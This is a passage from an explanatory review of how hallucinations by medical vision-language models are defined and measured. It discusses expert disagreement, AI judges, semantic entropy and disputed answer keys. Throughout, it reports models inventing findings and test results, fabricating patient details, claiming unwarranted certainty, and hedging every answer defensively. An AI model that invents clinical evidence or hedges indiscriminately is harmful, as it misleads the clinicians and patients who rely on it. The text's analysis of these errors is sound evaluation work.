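One objection to the majority test is that the majority can be wrong, as most of the dermatologists were on most of the difficult skin photographs. A model that found the tiny invasive cancer on the breast slide would also have failed the test, because two of the three panel members missed it at first.

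The result also depends on which experts the evaluator asks. Suppose 60% of gastroenterologists would score the colitis image 2 and the other 40% would score it 1. If the evaluator picks five at random, there is a 68% chance that most of them will answer 2. There is a 32% chance that most will answer 1, and then "score 1" would pass.

Even if the majority answer is usually the best guess available, disagreeing with it isn't enough to make an output a hallucination. By that standard, the two gastroenterologists who answered 1 would have hallucinated too. The majority answer is still a good reference when a developer wants to know how often a model agrees with most specialists.

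The range test avoids this problem, but a model may detect something that no expert can see. In 2018, Google researchers led by Ryan Poplin trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network correctly identified which was which about 97% of the time. Eye specialists knew of no way to do this. An evaluator who treated their opinions as the limit of what a photograph can reveal would have mistaken the network's correct answers for guesses or inventions.

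But Poplin's team knew each patient's sex from other records and could check every answer. The retinal example therefore shows that expert opinion can be too narrow a standard, not that evaluators should believe a model whenever it goes beyond the experts. A model that scores the colitis image 3 would need similar support, such as evidence that its scores predict which patients later need surgery better than the gastroenterologists' scores do. Even then, this would show that the model had found a useful warning sign, not that the Mayo score is 3, because the Mayo score describes what is visible.

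The range also depends on the number of readers. If 10% of gastroenterologists would sincerely score the image 3, a group of five has a 59% chance of including none of them. A larger group is more likely to include a score entered by mistake. If each reader has a 2% chance of entering a 3 by mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10% with five readers and 64% with fifty. An evaluator can deal with both problems by asking the readers to look again. Those who entered a 3 by mistake will withdraw it, and those who missed something may change their minds. An answer outside the range is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model invented anything.

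### Reporting things that are not there

"Deep ulcer" and "confirmed by biopsy" can't be defended as opinions if there was no ulcer and no biopsy. Both outputs fail the evidence test, even though one gives the most popular score.

The other tests can easily miss invented evidence because it often sounds right. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a statement can be clinically plausible and still have little to do with the image. A model trained on many reports of moderate colitis might mention erosions whenever it gives a score of 2, even if the image shows none.

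*The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*, a 2025 benchmark of clinical skills, paired medical text with images that did not belong to it and tested whether models detected the mismatch. The best performer, Claude 3.5, detected 35.0% of the mismatches, and GPT-4o detected 8.8%. Both models are now old, and a model can miss a mismatch without inventing a finding. But the result suggests that these models often relied on the text and made little use of the image.

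The evidence test is hard to apply mainly because someone has to decide what the image shows. Radiologists disagreed about whether many of the marked spots on lung scans were nodules, so an evaluator who trusted only one of them might call a real nodule an invention. Written records are incomplete too. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) re-examines a project that compared labels taken from AI-written reports with labels taken from the original reports. Because an original report may leave out a visible finding, the audit uses the term "automated report-label discordance" for a mismatch instead of "hallucination", which describes more than the project measured.

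When experts disagree about a finding, the evaluator can apply the range test to it. In the constructed case, all five gastroenterologists looked and none saw an ulcer. If one of them had seen an ulcer and still saw it on a second look, "deep ulcer" would be a disputed observation.

Expert disagreement probably can't explain most invented findings. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models on chest X-rays, models most often invented cloudy areas in the lung, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts. Doctors in the *CheXthought* dataset agreed closely about the last two.

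*HalluCXR* also counts omissions as hallucinations, and they make up 30% of its 44,888 cases. Under the evidence test, a model that leaves an ulcer out of its report has made an error, possibly a dangerous one, but hasn't hallucinated. If it writes "no ulcer" when the image plainly shows one, it has hallucinated, because it has made a false statement about the evidence.

### Claiming too much certainty

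An evaluator can check the claim "any expert would agree" without knowing the correct score. Two of the five experts disagreed, so the claim is false. The overclaiming test is therefore especially useful in disputed cases, because the evaluator can check what the experts answered even if there is no fact about where mild inflammation ends. But the evaluator needs several independent readings, since one expert's score or a panel's final verdict doesn't show whether the experts agreed.

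The most serious objection is that a model could avoid ever being wrong by adding "readers may differ" to every score. *GI-Bench* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a test of 12 AI models on endoscopy images, describes a similar "defensive" style in recommendations for patients' care. Models listed every possible treatment, which tends to earn points for safety but doesn't help a doctor choose. The researchers also had the same disclaimer added to all free-text answers, stating that the assessment was speculative. Because it appeared on every answer, it couldn't help a doctor decide which ones to doubt.

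Training against hallucination may encourage this habit. Khanal and colleagues trained models to find and correct hallucinated sentences in endoscopy reports. The method improved most results but did worse than ordinary training at naming the part of the body. In their reply to reviewers, they suggest that the method may have made the models' answers "overly conservative", although they had no experiment to confirm this.

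The reply to the objection is that a hedge is also a claim and can be wrong. "Readers may differ between 1 and 2" is informative about the constructed image because the readers did split between those scores. If all five had scored it 2, the same sentence would have misrepresented their agreement. "The score could be anything from 0 to 3" would be misleading about either image. Evaluators should therefore check for too much doubt as well as too much certainty. They can rarely judge this from one answer, but if a model predicts disagreement on 100 images and experts disagree on only five of them, its hedges are almost useless as predictions of disagreement.

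Excessive hedging is still usually better described as unhelpful than as hallucination. No hospital would want to use a model that answers "unclear" to every question, but such a model has not invented any facts.

### Changing the answer

If a model scores the same image 1 the first time and 2 the next, with no new information, at least one of the answers seems to have little basis. The repetition test relies on this idea and has the practical advantage of not requiring experts.

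But a model can repeat a falsehood reliably, as the one that invented the biopsy did in all ten attempts. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confident confabulation". In its example, a model shown an image of the cecum, the pouch at the start of the large bowel, answered "colon" in eight of ten attempts and "cecum" in the other two. The reference answer was "cecum", so the researchers counted "colon" as a hallucination that repeating the question had not revealed.

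The cecum answer is a weak example of a confabulation because many anatomists count the cecum as the first part of the colon, so the answer was arguably just less specific than the reference. The general point still holds, because a model that has learned something false will tend to repeat it.

The test can also be too harsh. Pathologists who reread atypia slides often changed their diagnosis, and few people would say they had hallucinated. A model that moves between 1 and 2 on a borderline image stays within the range of expert opinion.

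The variation does show that a single bare score leaves something out. The model that answered 1 six times and 2 four times would have described the image better by reporting both possibilities. Evaluators should therefore treat instability as a reason to check whether the model is overclaiming. They should also ignore changes that have a good reason, such as a new symptom in the patient's notes.

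### Judging each statement separately

Some of the difficulty comes from giving a whole output a single verdict. For example, "Score 2, confirmed by biopsy" combines a defensible score with an invented test result. In *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* (2026), the physician Lourdes Bahamonde distinguishes observed, inferred and verified statements, and stresses that an unverified statement is not necessarily false. Evaluators can use this distinction to ask a different question about each kind of statement.

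| Kind of statement | Example | When it is a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | "There is a deep ulcer" | The image shows no ulcer |
| Inferred | "The score is 2" | The findings give no reasonable basis for the score |
| Verified | "A biopsy confirmed it" | Nobody did the biopsy, or it showed something else |

Under this approach, "score 1" is a disputed inference, not a hallucination. "Score 3, deep ulcer" contains an invented observation, the ulcer, and the score has no support without it. In "score 2, and any expert would agree", the score is defensible but the claim about experts is false. The hedged answer contains no hallucination.

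If a hospital's record contains no biopsy report, a model's statement that the patient had a biopsy is unsupported. It could still be true, since the patient may have had a biopsy elsewhere, but it is a hallucination because the model presented it as fact without any basis.

Other researchers make similar distinctions. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which concerns descriptions of ordinary pictures, tells annotators to mark "this is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination when the beach could be anywhere, but to accept "this is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. The location isn't stated in either picture, but the tower is good evidence for it. *Med-StepBench* (2026) uses a separate definition of hallucination for each of four increasingly abstract steps in reading a medical image.

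A measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on whether reasonable inferences count as hallucinations. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Augnito Research (2026) studied notes that a language model had written from transcripts of 100 medical consultations. When an AI judge flagged every claim that nobody had explicitly made in the consultation, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The rate fell to 9.1% after the researchers told the judge to accept medically reasonable inferences and gave it medical reference material, which was close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. However, similar averages don't prove that the judge and the humans flagged the same claims, and Augnito, which develops medical software, has an interest in the lower figure.

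In the paper's sample consultation, a man who takes ibuprofen every day describes a burning pain in his stomach. The doctor never mentions peptic ulcer disease, but the AI-written note lists it as a diagnosis. The stricter judge called this a hallucination and the more lenient one accepted it. The inference is reasonable, but the note omits the word "likely", and the doctor had only just ordered the first tests. Another doctor would probably read it as a working diagnosis, while the patient might think it was confirmed.

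The same note records a smoking history of 15 "pack-years", the equivalent of a pack a day for 15 years. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years but never said how much. The amount is invented, which is easy to miss because the duration matches what he said.

Even under the more lenient rules, a note that mentions a test or procedure missing from the consultation counts as hallucinated, so "confirmed by biopsy" would fail under either set of rules.

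### Where published studies draw the line

Published studies often mix these kinds of mistake together. One example is Gut-VLM, a collection of endoscopy reports that Khanal and colleagues made with ChatGPT. Four gastroenterologists marked and corrected the hallucinated sentences. About 68% of the reports contained both correct and hallucinated sentences, and 1.7% contained only hallucinated ones.

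Khanal and colleagues don't report how many of the four experts reviewed each report or how often they agreed. They checked consistency only in a different task, where one expert rated the quality of other models' reports. They showed this expert the same report five times among the others, and the ratings of it varied by about 11% of their average. This gives some idea of how consistently one person rates quality, but it doesn't show whether a second gastroenterologist would have marked the same sentences. None of the three peer reviewers asked about agreement between the experts in their published comments.

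An invention and a difference of opinion also get the same label. If a report described inflammation as moderate and the expert thought it was mild, the sentence would be marked the same way as one that described a polyp nobody could see. Disputed grades may therefore have raised the hallucination count, but they may also have lowered it, because the experts started from ChatGPT's wording and might have accepted grades they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

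Later researchers rely on these decisions. Lawal and colleagues tested five models on 4,392 questions from Gut-VLM and used software to compare the answers with the corrected ones. They counted any answer with less than a perfect score as hallucinated, and rates ranged from 44.1% to 76.5%. They describe this threshold as deliberately conservative, but it is conservative only about calling an answer correct. An answer can very easily count as a hallucination, as the cecum example shows.

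In GI-Bench, Zhu and colleagues come closer to the evidence test. They use "over-interpretation" for reports in which models described features that did not exist, such as particular patterns of blood vessels or textures in the bowel's lining. These invented observations are dangerous because they make a report sound careful. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many they found.

Their numerical scores measure more than hallucination. Graders rated each description's factual accuracy from 1 to 5, and a perfect score required it to match both the image and the reference answer strictly. A model could lose points for inventing a blood vessel pattern or for disagreeing with the reference about a real one. On a sample of 60 images, GPT-4o averaged 1.4 for accuracy and 4.3 for language, while junior endoscopists averaged 2.9 and 3.4. The doctors' low accuracy score also suggests that the scale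 measured more than invented details.

GI-Bench also contains fewer disputed cases than a hospital would see. Two experienced endoscopists labelled each image independently, using pathology or clinical reports where available, then settled disagreements by discussion. The team removed or relabelled ambiguous images. A mismatch with the label is therefore more likely to be a real mistake, but the results can't show how models behave when experts disagree. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the two endoscopists initially agreed.

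*Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions* (Vaira, Lechien and colleagues, 2025) separated the model's reasonable mistakes from its unreasonable ones. The researchers showed the model 100 photographs of mouth lesions. Five clinicians, each with more than 20 years of experience, discussed every image until they all agreed on a diagnosis. The model matched them on 85 of the lesions. The clinicians judged ten of the model's 15 wrong diagnoses plausible, meaning that a clinician might reasonably have considered them, and the other five implausible.

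This is close to the range test, and it is more informative than a simple count of errors. However, a plausible mistake can still be harmful. A clinician could reasonably consider a benign condition when the patient has cancer, and the model classified three malignant lesions as benign. The answer is still wrong, and the label "plausible" shows only that the mistake was an understandable inference.

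The model did much worse on the healthy mouths. It had been instructed to state clearly when it found no lesion, but it reported a lesion in seven of the ten photographs. These are the study's clearest hallucinations, because the panel saw no lesion in those photographs. The 85% accuracy figure excludes these errors because it covers only the photographs with lesions. Across all 110 photographs, the model was right on 88, or 80%.

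Vaira and colleagues did not keep the clinicians' individual opinions from before the panel reached agreement, and state that kappa therefore did not apply. Those opinions would have shown whether any of the five clinicians had first made one of the ten "plausible" mistakes. If one had, the model's answer would have fallen within the range of expert opinion, and the panel's agreement would have hidden a disputed case.

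## How well do people and AI judges find errors?

Evaluators can only classify an error, such as an invented ulcer or a wrong dose, after somebody notices it. People who check AI-written medical text miss many errors. AI judges, language models that grade another model's output, find some of these. But experts then have to decide whether the AI judge was right, and they often disagree with each other too.

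### Three rounds of checking

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied 541 chatbot answers to questions that patients or parents might ask about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. For 140 answers, they had prompted the chatbot to include a factual error. They split the answers at line breaks and focused on 1,741 passages that made a factual claim. The dataset is called MDHJudgments.

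In the first round, 20 annotators (medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers) marked the passages they thought contained an error. Unlike the annotators in HalluScoring, they had no verified answers to compare the text with, and their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15). They disagreed on 402 passages, unanimously found an error in only six, and unanimously found none in the other 1,333.

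In the second round, GPT-5 judged each passage and gave a short reason for its verdict. In the third, adjudicators reviewed 834 passages. On nearly all of them, the annotators had disagreed or GPT-5 had reported an error that no annotator had marked. At least one general practitioner and one fact-checker reviewed each of these passages. The doctors answered from their own knowledge, while the fact-checkers had to look for a published source.

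Cecil and Freedman then scored the AI judge and the individual annotators against three answer keys. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are listed as errors in the key. Recall is the share of errors listed in the key that the judge or annotator flagged.

| Answer key | Scored against it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only passages on which all annotators agreed | AI judge | 2% | 83% |
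| With medical adjudication added | AI judge | 90% | 71% |
| With fact-checking added | AI judge | 90% | 80% |
| With medical adjudication added | One annotator | 87% | 21% |
| With fact-checking added | One annotator | 75% | 20% |

The first three rows use the same AI judge and differ only in the key. The judge found five of the six errors in the unanimous key. It also flagged around 200 or more other passages, which all counted as false alarms because every annotator had accepted them.

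Unanimity is a poor test when each annotator finds only about a fifth of the errors. If two such annotators work independently, they will both find the same 4% of errors, both miss 64%, and disagree on the remaining 32%. An answer key that keeps only the labels they agree on will leave out that 32% and count the 64% they both missed as correct passages.

Some of the missed errors were serious. In 35% of their initial judgements, the doctors thought the passage contained a mistake that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. The annotators' overall ratings often missed errors too. Most answers with three or more passages and a perfect average rating for accuracy contained at least one passage that ended up labelled as an error.

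### How far to trust the adjudicators

Two doctors reviewed 114 of the passages and agreed on 81% of them. Both found an error in 90 passages, neither found one in 2, and they disagreed on 22. Because 89% of all their verdicts were "error", chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, so alpha was only 0.05.

The doctors' "no error" verdicts were especially unreliable. Between them, the doctors accepted 24 of the 114 passages, but both accepted only two. The fact-checkers agreed less often (67%) but had a higher alpha (0.15), because they accepted more passages, which lowered the agreement expected by chance. Neither alpha shows that the "error" verdicts were wrong. The adjudicators saw mainly passages that somebody had already questioned, and they might have agreed better on a random sample with many plainly correct passages.

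Most passages had only one medical adjudicator. If a second doctor had read those 720 passages and disagreed at the same rate, about 140 of them would have become disputed cases.

The adjudicators also read the earlier comments, including the AI judge's, before giving a final verdict. In their initial judgements, the doctors found an error 65% of the time and said they would need to do research another 12% of the time. After reading the comments, they added errors in a further 20% of judgements. Sometimes a comment supplied a fact the doctor had overlooked. One chatbot answer said that Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis can cause greasy stools. A doctor accepted this until reading the AI judge's comment that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and doesn't usually have this effect. The doctor then called the claim a major error.

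But the wording of the questions makes the final figure hard to interpret. When the doctors reconsidered a passage, Cecil and Freedman asked them to assume that the comments were correct. A doctor who then answered "error" may only have meant that the passage would be wrong if the comments were right. The 65% may also be too high, because the opening question mentioned that some reviewers had noticed issues, and the doctors could go back and change their first answers. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but incorrect comment could sway an adjudicator, much as wrong AI advice can sway a doctor. They could measure this effect by attaching invented comments to correct passages.

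The annotators' instructions also partly explain their low recall. Cecil and Freedman told them that they didn't need to verify references, but told the medical adjudicators that a false reference could count as a minor error. Of the passages that the doctors labelled as errors, 21% had a comment about citations. Some annotators may therefore have missed errors because they weren't asked to check references.

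The AI judge also had an advantage, because its flags helped determine which passages the adjudicators saw. To test how much this mattered, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt and ran Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times. Against the key with medical adjudication, median recall was 67% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini, and precision was 82% and 83%. These figures are lower than the original judge's, but recall is still about three times that of an individual annotator. The test may understate precision, because a new flag on a passage that nobody had adjudicated counted as a false alarm, but every recall figure may be too high, since the key omits any error that everyone overlooked.

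There is therefore fairly strong evidence that an AI judge can find many errors that a single annotator misses, but the exact precision of 90% is much less certain.

Some passages remained disputed after all three rounds. In one, an annotator objected to a chatbot's claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can leave teenagers with long-term fatigue and dizziness. The fact-checker found no mention of these effects on hospital websites and called the claim a fabrication, but the doctor considered them possible complications. In another passage, the two adjudicators disagreed about a chatbot's claim that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200% to 300% of the usual calories. The fact-checker found a children's hospital document that said many teenagers need 30% to 50% more than usual, while the doctor thought many children do need two or three times the usual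 amount. The dataset still records agreement on this passage because it contained other mistakes, so both adjudicators labelled it an error.

Overall, the AI judge agreed with the fact-checkers more than the doctors did, scoring 0.40 against the doctors' 0.18 on a version of kappa that compares groups. An AI judge's verdicts may be closer to the results of a search of published sources than to a doctor's clinical judgement.

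### The same check on another dataset

Cecil and Freedman also applied their AI judge to MedExpert, an existing collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health in which experts had marked the errors. Medical adjudicators then reviewed 124 passages on which the judge and the experts disagreed. The judge had flagged 65 of these passages, and the adjudicators found errors in 51 of them (78%). The experts had marked the other 59, and the adjudicators found errors in 32 of them (54%).

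This suggests that MedExpert's labels miss some errors and include some that other doctors would not consider errors. But MedExpert focused on errors that could cause clinical harm, whereas the adjudicators used a broader definition. Some of the additional errors were minor, such as a claim about using stirrups during amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb. Others could matter, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal afterwards. Cecil and Freedman say their results are not an audit of MedExpert by its own standards.

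### When AI judges disagree with one another

AI judges can differ widely in how readily they report hallucinations. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five AI judges grade feedback from two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students, with 200 responses from each model. The judges had to flag any response that presented an invented or unsupported claim as fact, or that added details about the patient. A "lone flag" in the table is one that no other judge shared.

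| AI judge | Responses flagged (of 400) | Lone flags | Flags shared with another judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 121 (30%) | 39 | 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74 (19%) | 15 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69 (17%) | 8 | 88% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 51 (13%) | 2 | 96% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 16 (4%) | 3 | 81% |

The range is even wider when the coaches are considered separately. Granite flagged one coach 3.5% of the time, while GPT-6.1 Sol flagged the other 39% of the time. All five judges flagged the coach based on Qwen3-8B more often, but the difference was too large to put down to chance only for GPT-6.1 Sol (39% against 21.5%).

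GPT-6.1 Sol may have caught real hallucinations that the other judges overlooked in the 39 responses that it alone flagged. No dental expert graded the responses, so these flags don't show that it raises too many false alarms. In MDHJudgments, adjudicators upheld most of the errors that only the AI judge had reported. A judge that flags more responses will also tend to have more flags that no other judge shares, however accurate it is.

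Shared flags aren't proof of an error either, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. A judge with few lone flags may be missing many errors. Granite had only three, but it failed 79 times to flag a response that at least two other judges had flagged. DeShong and colleagues propose sending the lone flags to experts, which seems sensible. The experts should also review some responses that no judge flagged, since otherwise they cannot find errors that all five judges missed.

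### Radiologists marking the same report

Radiologists who check the same report tend to mark different errors. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested a model that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic developed to draft chest X-ray reports. Nine radiologists reviewed 561 cases, with three radiologists on each case. They corrected both the AI draft and the radiologist's original report without knowing which was which.

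For more than 80% of the errors, only one of the three reviewers marked the problem. Even this overstates their agreement, because two reviewers counted as agreeing whenever they changed the same sentence, even if their changes differed. In one case, reviewers corrected the position of the same catheter but put its tip in different places. The reviewers also scored each report from 1 (a critical error) to 3 (acceptable as it stood). Their agreement on these scores, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.44 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

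The pattern was similar for reports written by radiologists, so it isn't peculiar to AI text. Sharma and colleagues attribute it to differences in reporting preferences and in how readily radiologists flag an error. Some reviewers may also have missed errors, since leaving a sentence alone can mean either accepting it or not noticing the problem.

The three most senior radiologists later reviewed every case that anyone had marked as critical and decided each one by majority vote. The share of AI reports with a critical error fell from 4.6% to 3.1%, and the share of original reports fell from 3.0% to 1.2%. The comparison became less favorable to the AI, whose rate went from about 1.5 to about 2.6 times that of the original reports. The senior radiologists didn't check the remaining reports, so they couldn't find critical errors that all three reviewers had missed.

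Radiologists disagree even when they don't have to interpret an image. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 100 CT reports three times each and insert up to seven errors. Two radiologists compared each new version with the original report and logged every error they found. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two people rank the reports identically by number of errors and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. It was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for errors the radiologists considered clinically significant, so much of their disagreement was about which errors mattered. Every inserted error was meant to be significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged as significant.

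Corbière and colleagues built an AI tool, also called RadMatch, to do the same job. Its counts of significant errors had a tau of 0.45 with the radiologists' counts, about the same as the radiologists' low agreement with one another. For all errors, the tool's tau was 0.53, well below the radiologists' 0.69.

When radiologists audited the tool's decisions on 60 other cases, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. But they could see each decision before giving their own, just as the adjudicators in MDHJudgments could see the comments. They also agreed with the tool on only 75 of the 100 errors it had labeled significant.

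Smaller studies have similar results. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists agreed on the risk category of 55% of AI-written chest X-ray reports, for a kappa of 0.30. On a separate question about safety, both gave every report the same label, so they agreed 100% of the time. Kappa was undefined for that question because the agreement expected by chance was also 100%, which makes the formula divide by zero.

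AI judges' ratings often resemble those of human readers in groups like these. *RadJEPA* (2026) had two clinicians and three AI judges grade 500 chest X-ray reports, and each pair of raters it plotted was within one point on more than 90% of them. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025), replacing one human reader with GPT-4o did not significantly change agreement about the types of error in trainees' reports. Neither result shows that the AI judges were right. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, and when readers often disagree, a model can agree with them as much as they agree with each other without being accurate.

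Judges may agree more when the question is simpler. The emergency physician John Lee, writing as hitdoc in *Medicine Doesn't Have a Ground Truth*, describes a June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which 12 clinicians scored AI answers to 100 real clinical queries. Three of them scored each answer on a four-point scale, and alpha was between 0.10 and 0.20. By Lee's account, agreement became respectable only when the researchers reduced the scores to "acceptable" and "unacceptable". But a yes-or-no question doesn't guarantee agreement, since the doctors in MDHJudgments had an alpha of 0.05 on whether a passage contained an error.

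### Asking the model again

Evaluators can also use the repetition test to look for errors. The usual measure of how much the answers vary is semantic entropy, which groups them by meaning so that differences in wording don't count. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a model that gives the capital of Canada as "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". The first and last mean the same thing, so there are three groups. All four answers are wrong, since the capital is Ottawa, and the spread suggests that the model is guessing.

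Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, tried this on 706 questions about medical images. They asked GPT-4o each question 15 times, at a setting that makes its answers more varied. The same model then compared the answers in pairs and grouped two together only if each implied the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, entropy is the sum of −p × log10(p) over all the groups. It is 0 when all 15 answers mean the same thing and about 1.18 when all 15 differ in meaning.

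GPT-4o answered 51.7% of all the questions correctly. After the researchers rejected every question with an entropy above 0.3, it answered 76.3% of the remaining 334 correctly. But the filter mostly kept the easy questions. In one of the two datasets, it kept 114 of 125 questions about the type of scan and only 11 of 125 about what was abnormal. Accuracy in that dataset rose from 59% to 79%, but the change in the mix of questions would have raised it to about 73% even if accuracy on each type had stayed the same.

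GPT-4o got four of the remaining 11 abnormality questions right, which are the questions closest to diagnosis. The filter slightly lowered the newer GPT-4.1's accuracy on these questions, from 12.8% to 9.7%.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that low entropy can be misleading, because entropy is zero when a model always gives the same wrong answer. In one example from Wienholt and colleagues, GPT-4o consistently gave the wrong answer "Noncontrast MRI".

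High entropy can also mislead, especially in a disputed case. Suppose a model grades the colitis image on which three gastroenterologists answered "moderate" and two answered "mild". The table shows how the cut-off of 0.3 would treat four possible sets of 15 answers.

| Fifteen answers | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 "severe" | 0 | Kept |
| 9 "moderate", 6 "mild" | 0.292 | Just kept |
| 8 "moderate", 7 "mild" | 0.3001 | Just rejected |
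| 8 "moderate", 5 "mild", 2 "mild to moderate" | 0.42 | Rejected |

The filter keeps the grade that none of the gastroenterologists gave. It also keeps the second set, which matches their three-to-two split exactly, but a single changed answer would push that set over the cut-off. The filter rejects the last set partly because the two hedged answers form a separate group. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes a similar problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". The first answer implies the second but not the reverse, so semantic entropy counts them as different even though both can be correct.

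Researchers still use this kind of measure on medical images. *VIHD* (2026) refines it by also sampling answers with some of the image information masked, but still treats answers that vary widely in meaning as a sign of hallucination.

Evaluators may be able to distinguish a model's ignorance from ambiguity in the question. One approach in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) compares answers under different interpretations of the question. If the answers differ between interpretations but are stable within each one, the question was ambiguous. If they vary even under a single interpretation, the model probably lacks knowledge. For the colitis image, an evaluator could specify which findings count as "moderate" and check whether the model then gives the same grade each time. Finding out whether experts disagree about the image would still require asking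 several of them.

*Large language model for interpreting the Paris classification of colorectal polyps* (Massimi, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's variation with that of experts. GPT-4o classified the shapes of 100 polyps from five still frames of each, in three separate runs. Three expert endoscopists and three less experienced ones classified the same polyps.

| Raters | Average agreement between pairs | Kappa |
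|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, three runs | 76.7% | 0.522 |
| Three experts | 67.3% | 0.500 |
| Three non-experts | 64.0% | 0.462 |

GPT-4o gave different answers in about 23% of the comparisons between runs. An evaluator who treated every change as a sign of hallucination would flag many of these polyps, even though pairs of experts disagreed more often. The model may have changed its answers on the same polyps that divided the experts, and its variation would then reflect real ambiguity. The overall figures don't show whether it did, because the model could have the same kappa while changing its answers on different polyps. Repeated runs of one model are also more like one endoscopist reading the images three times than like three endoscopists.

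GPT-4o's pairwise agreement was more than nine percentage points above the experts', but its kappa was almost the same. These figures imply that GPT-4o's runs would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance, compared with 35% for the experts. Its chance agreement was probably higher because it called so many polyps sessile (without a stalk). It gave that answer for 15 of the 17 polyps that had a stalk according to the reference labels, whereas the experts recognised 14 of the 17. Because this tendency is so strong, asking the model again is unlikely to reveal the error.

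## How should a model be scored against a disputed answer key?

Published tests usually score a model with one number, the share of its answers that match a key. When experts disagree about a case, the key normally lists the answer most of them gave. Experts who gave a different answer then lose points, and a weak model can score nearly the same as a good doctor.

### Why experts score badly on disputed cases

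Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, compare taking a test with a disputed answer key to tossing a biased coin. Let p be the probability that an expert gives the majority answer. If the key lists the majority answer, the expert's expected accuracy is p. On images that split gastroenterologists three to two, p is about 0.6, so another equally good gastroenterologist should expect to score about 60%.

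Luck is unlikely to raise that score much on a long test. If each image independently has probability p of a match, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the score on N images is √(p(1 − p)/N). For 100 images and a p of 0.6, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a score of 80% would be about four standard errors above the expected 60%.

| Probability of giving the majority answer | Chance of at least 50 out of 100 | Chance of at least 80 out of 100 | Chance of at least 8 out of 10 |
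|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing between two answers) | 0.54 | Practically 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.000016 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | Practically 1 | Over 0.99 | 0.93 |

A score of 60% may therefore be as good as any expert could expect. It is also only ten points better than guessing between two answers, so it is hard to tell an expert from a novice with a test full of disputed images.

A model can exceed this limit, although Elangovan and colleagues write that it applies to any classifier, human or machine. A model that always gives the majority answer would score 100 out of 100 on these images and beat the average expert by 40 points. Ordinary training pushes models toward this, because a model trained on many experts' labels makes the fewest mistakes by giving the most common label. The model would need to predict how specialists usually read such images, which doesn't require more medical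 knowledge than they have.

The significance of the model's lead over a single doctor depends on why the doctors disagree. If they disagree because they sometimes make mistakes, the majority answer is usually right, and the model really does make fewer mistakes than one doctor. If they draw the line between "mild" and "moderate" at different points, the model has only learned where doctors typically draw it.

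The coin model can also be wrong because doctors have habits. Suppose five gastroenterologists agree perfectly about which images show more inflammation, but each has a different cut-off for "moderate", much as the eye specialists did for plus disease. An image just above the middle doctor's cut-off gets three votes for "moderate", and an image just below it gets three votes for "mild". If half the images are of each kind, the middle doctor is always in the majority and scores 100%, while the other four score 50% each.

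The average is still 60%, as the formula predicts, but one expert in five has a score that would be practically impossible under the coin model. That doctor has the most typical cut-off but is no more skilled than the others. A researcher who compares a model with a single doctor could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which doctor they asked.

### What happened on chest X-rays

CheXpert is a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. For 500 of them, five radiologists independently recorded whether each of nine findings was present, and their majority answer became the key. Elangovan and colleagues compared the answers of three other radiologists and four AI models with this key. Newer models have replaced all four, so the results are better evidence about the test than about current AI.

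The table shows accuracy for three of the findings. "Support devices" are objects such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding | Split among the five radiologists | X-rays | Three other radiologists | Gemini 3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 |
| | 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 |
| | 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 7 |
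| | 4–1 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 7 |
| | 3–2 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 3 |
| Lung opacity | 5–0 | 269 | 96% | 89% | 7 |
| | 4–1 | 125 | 83% | 82% | 1 |
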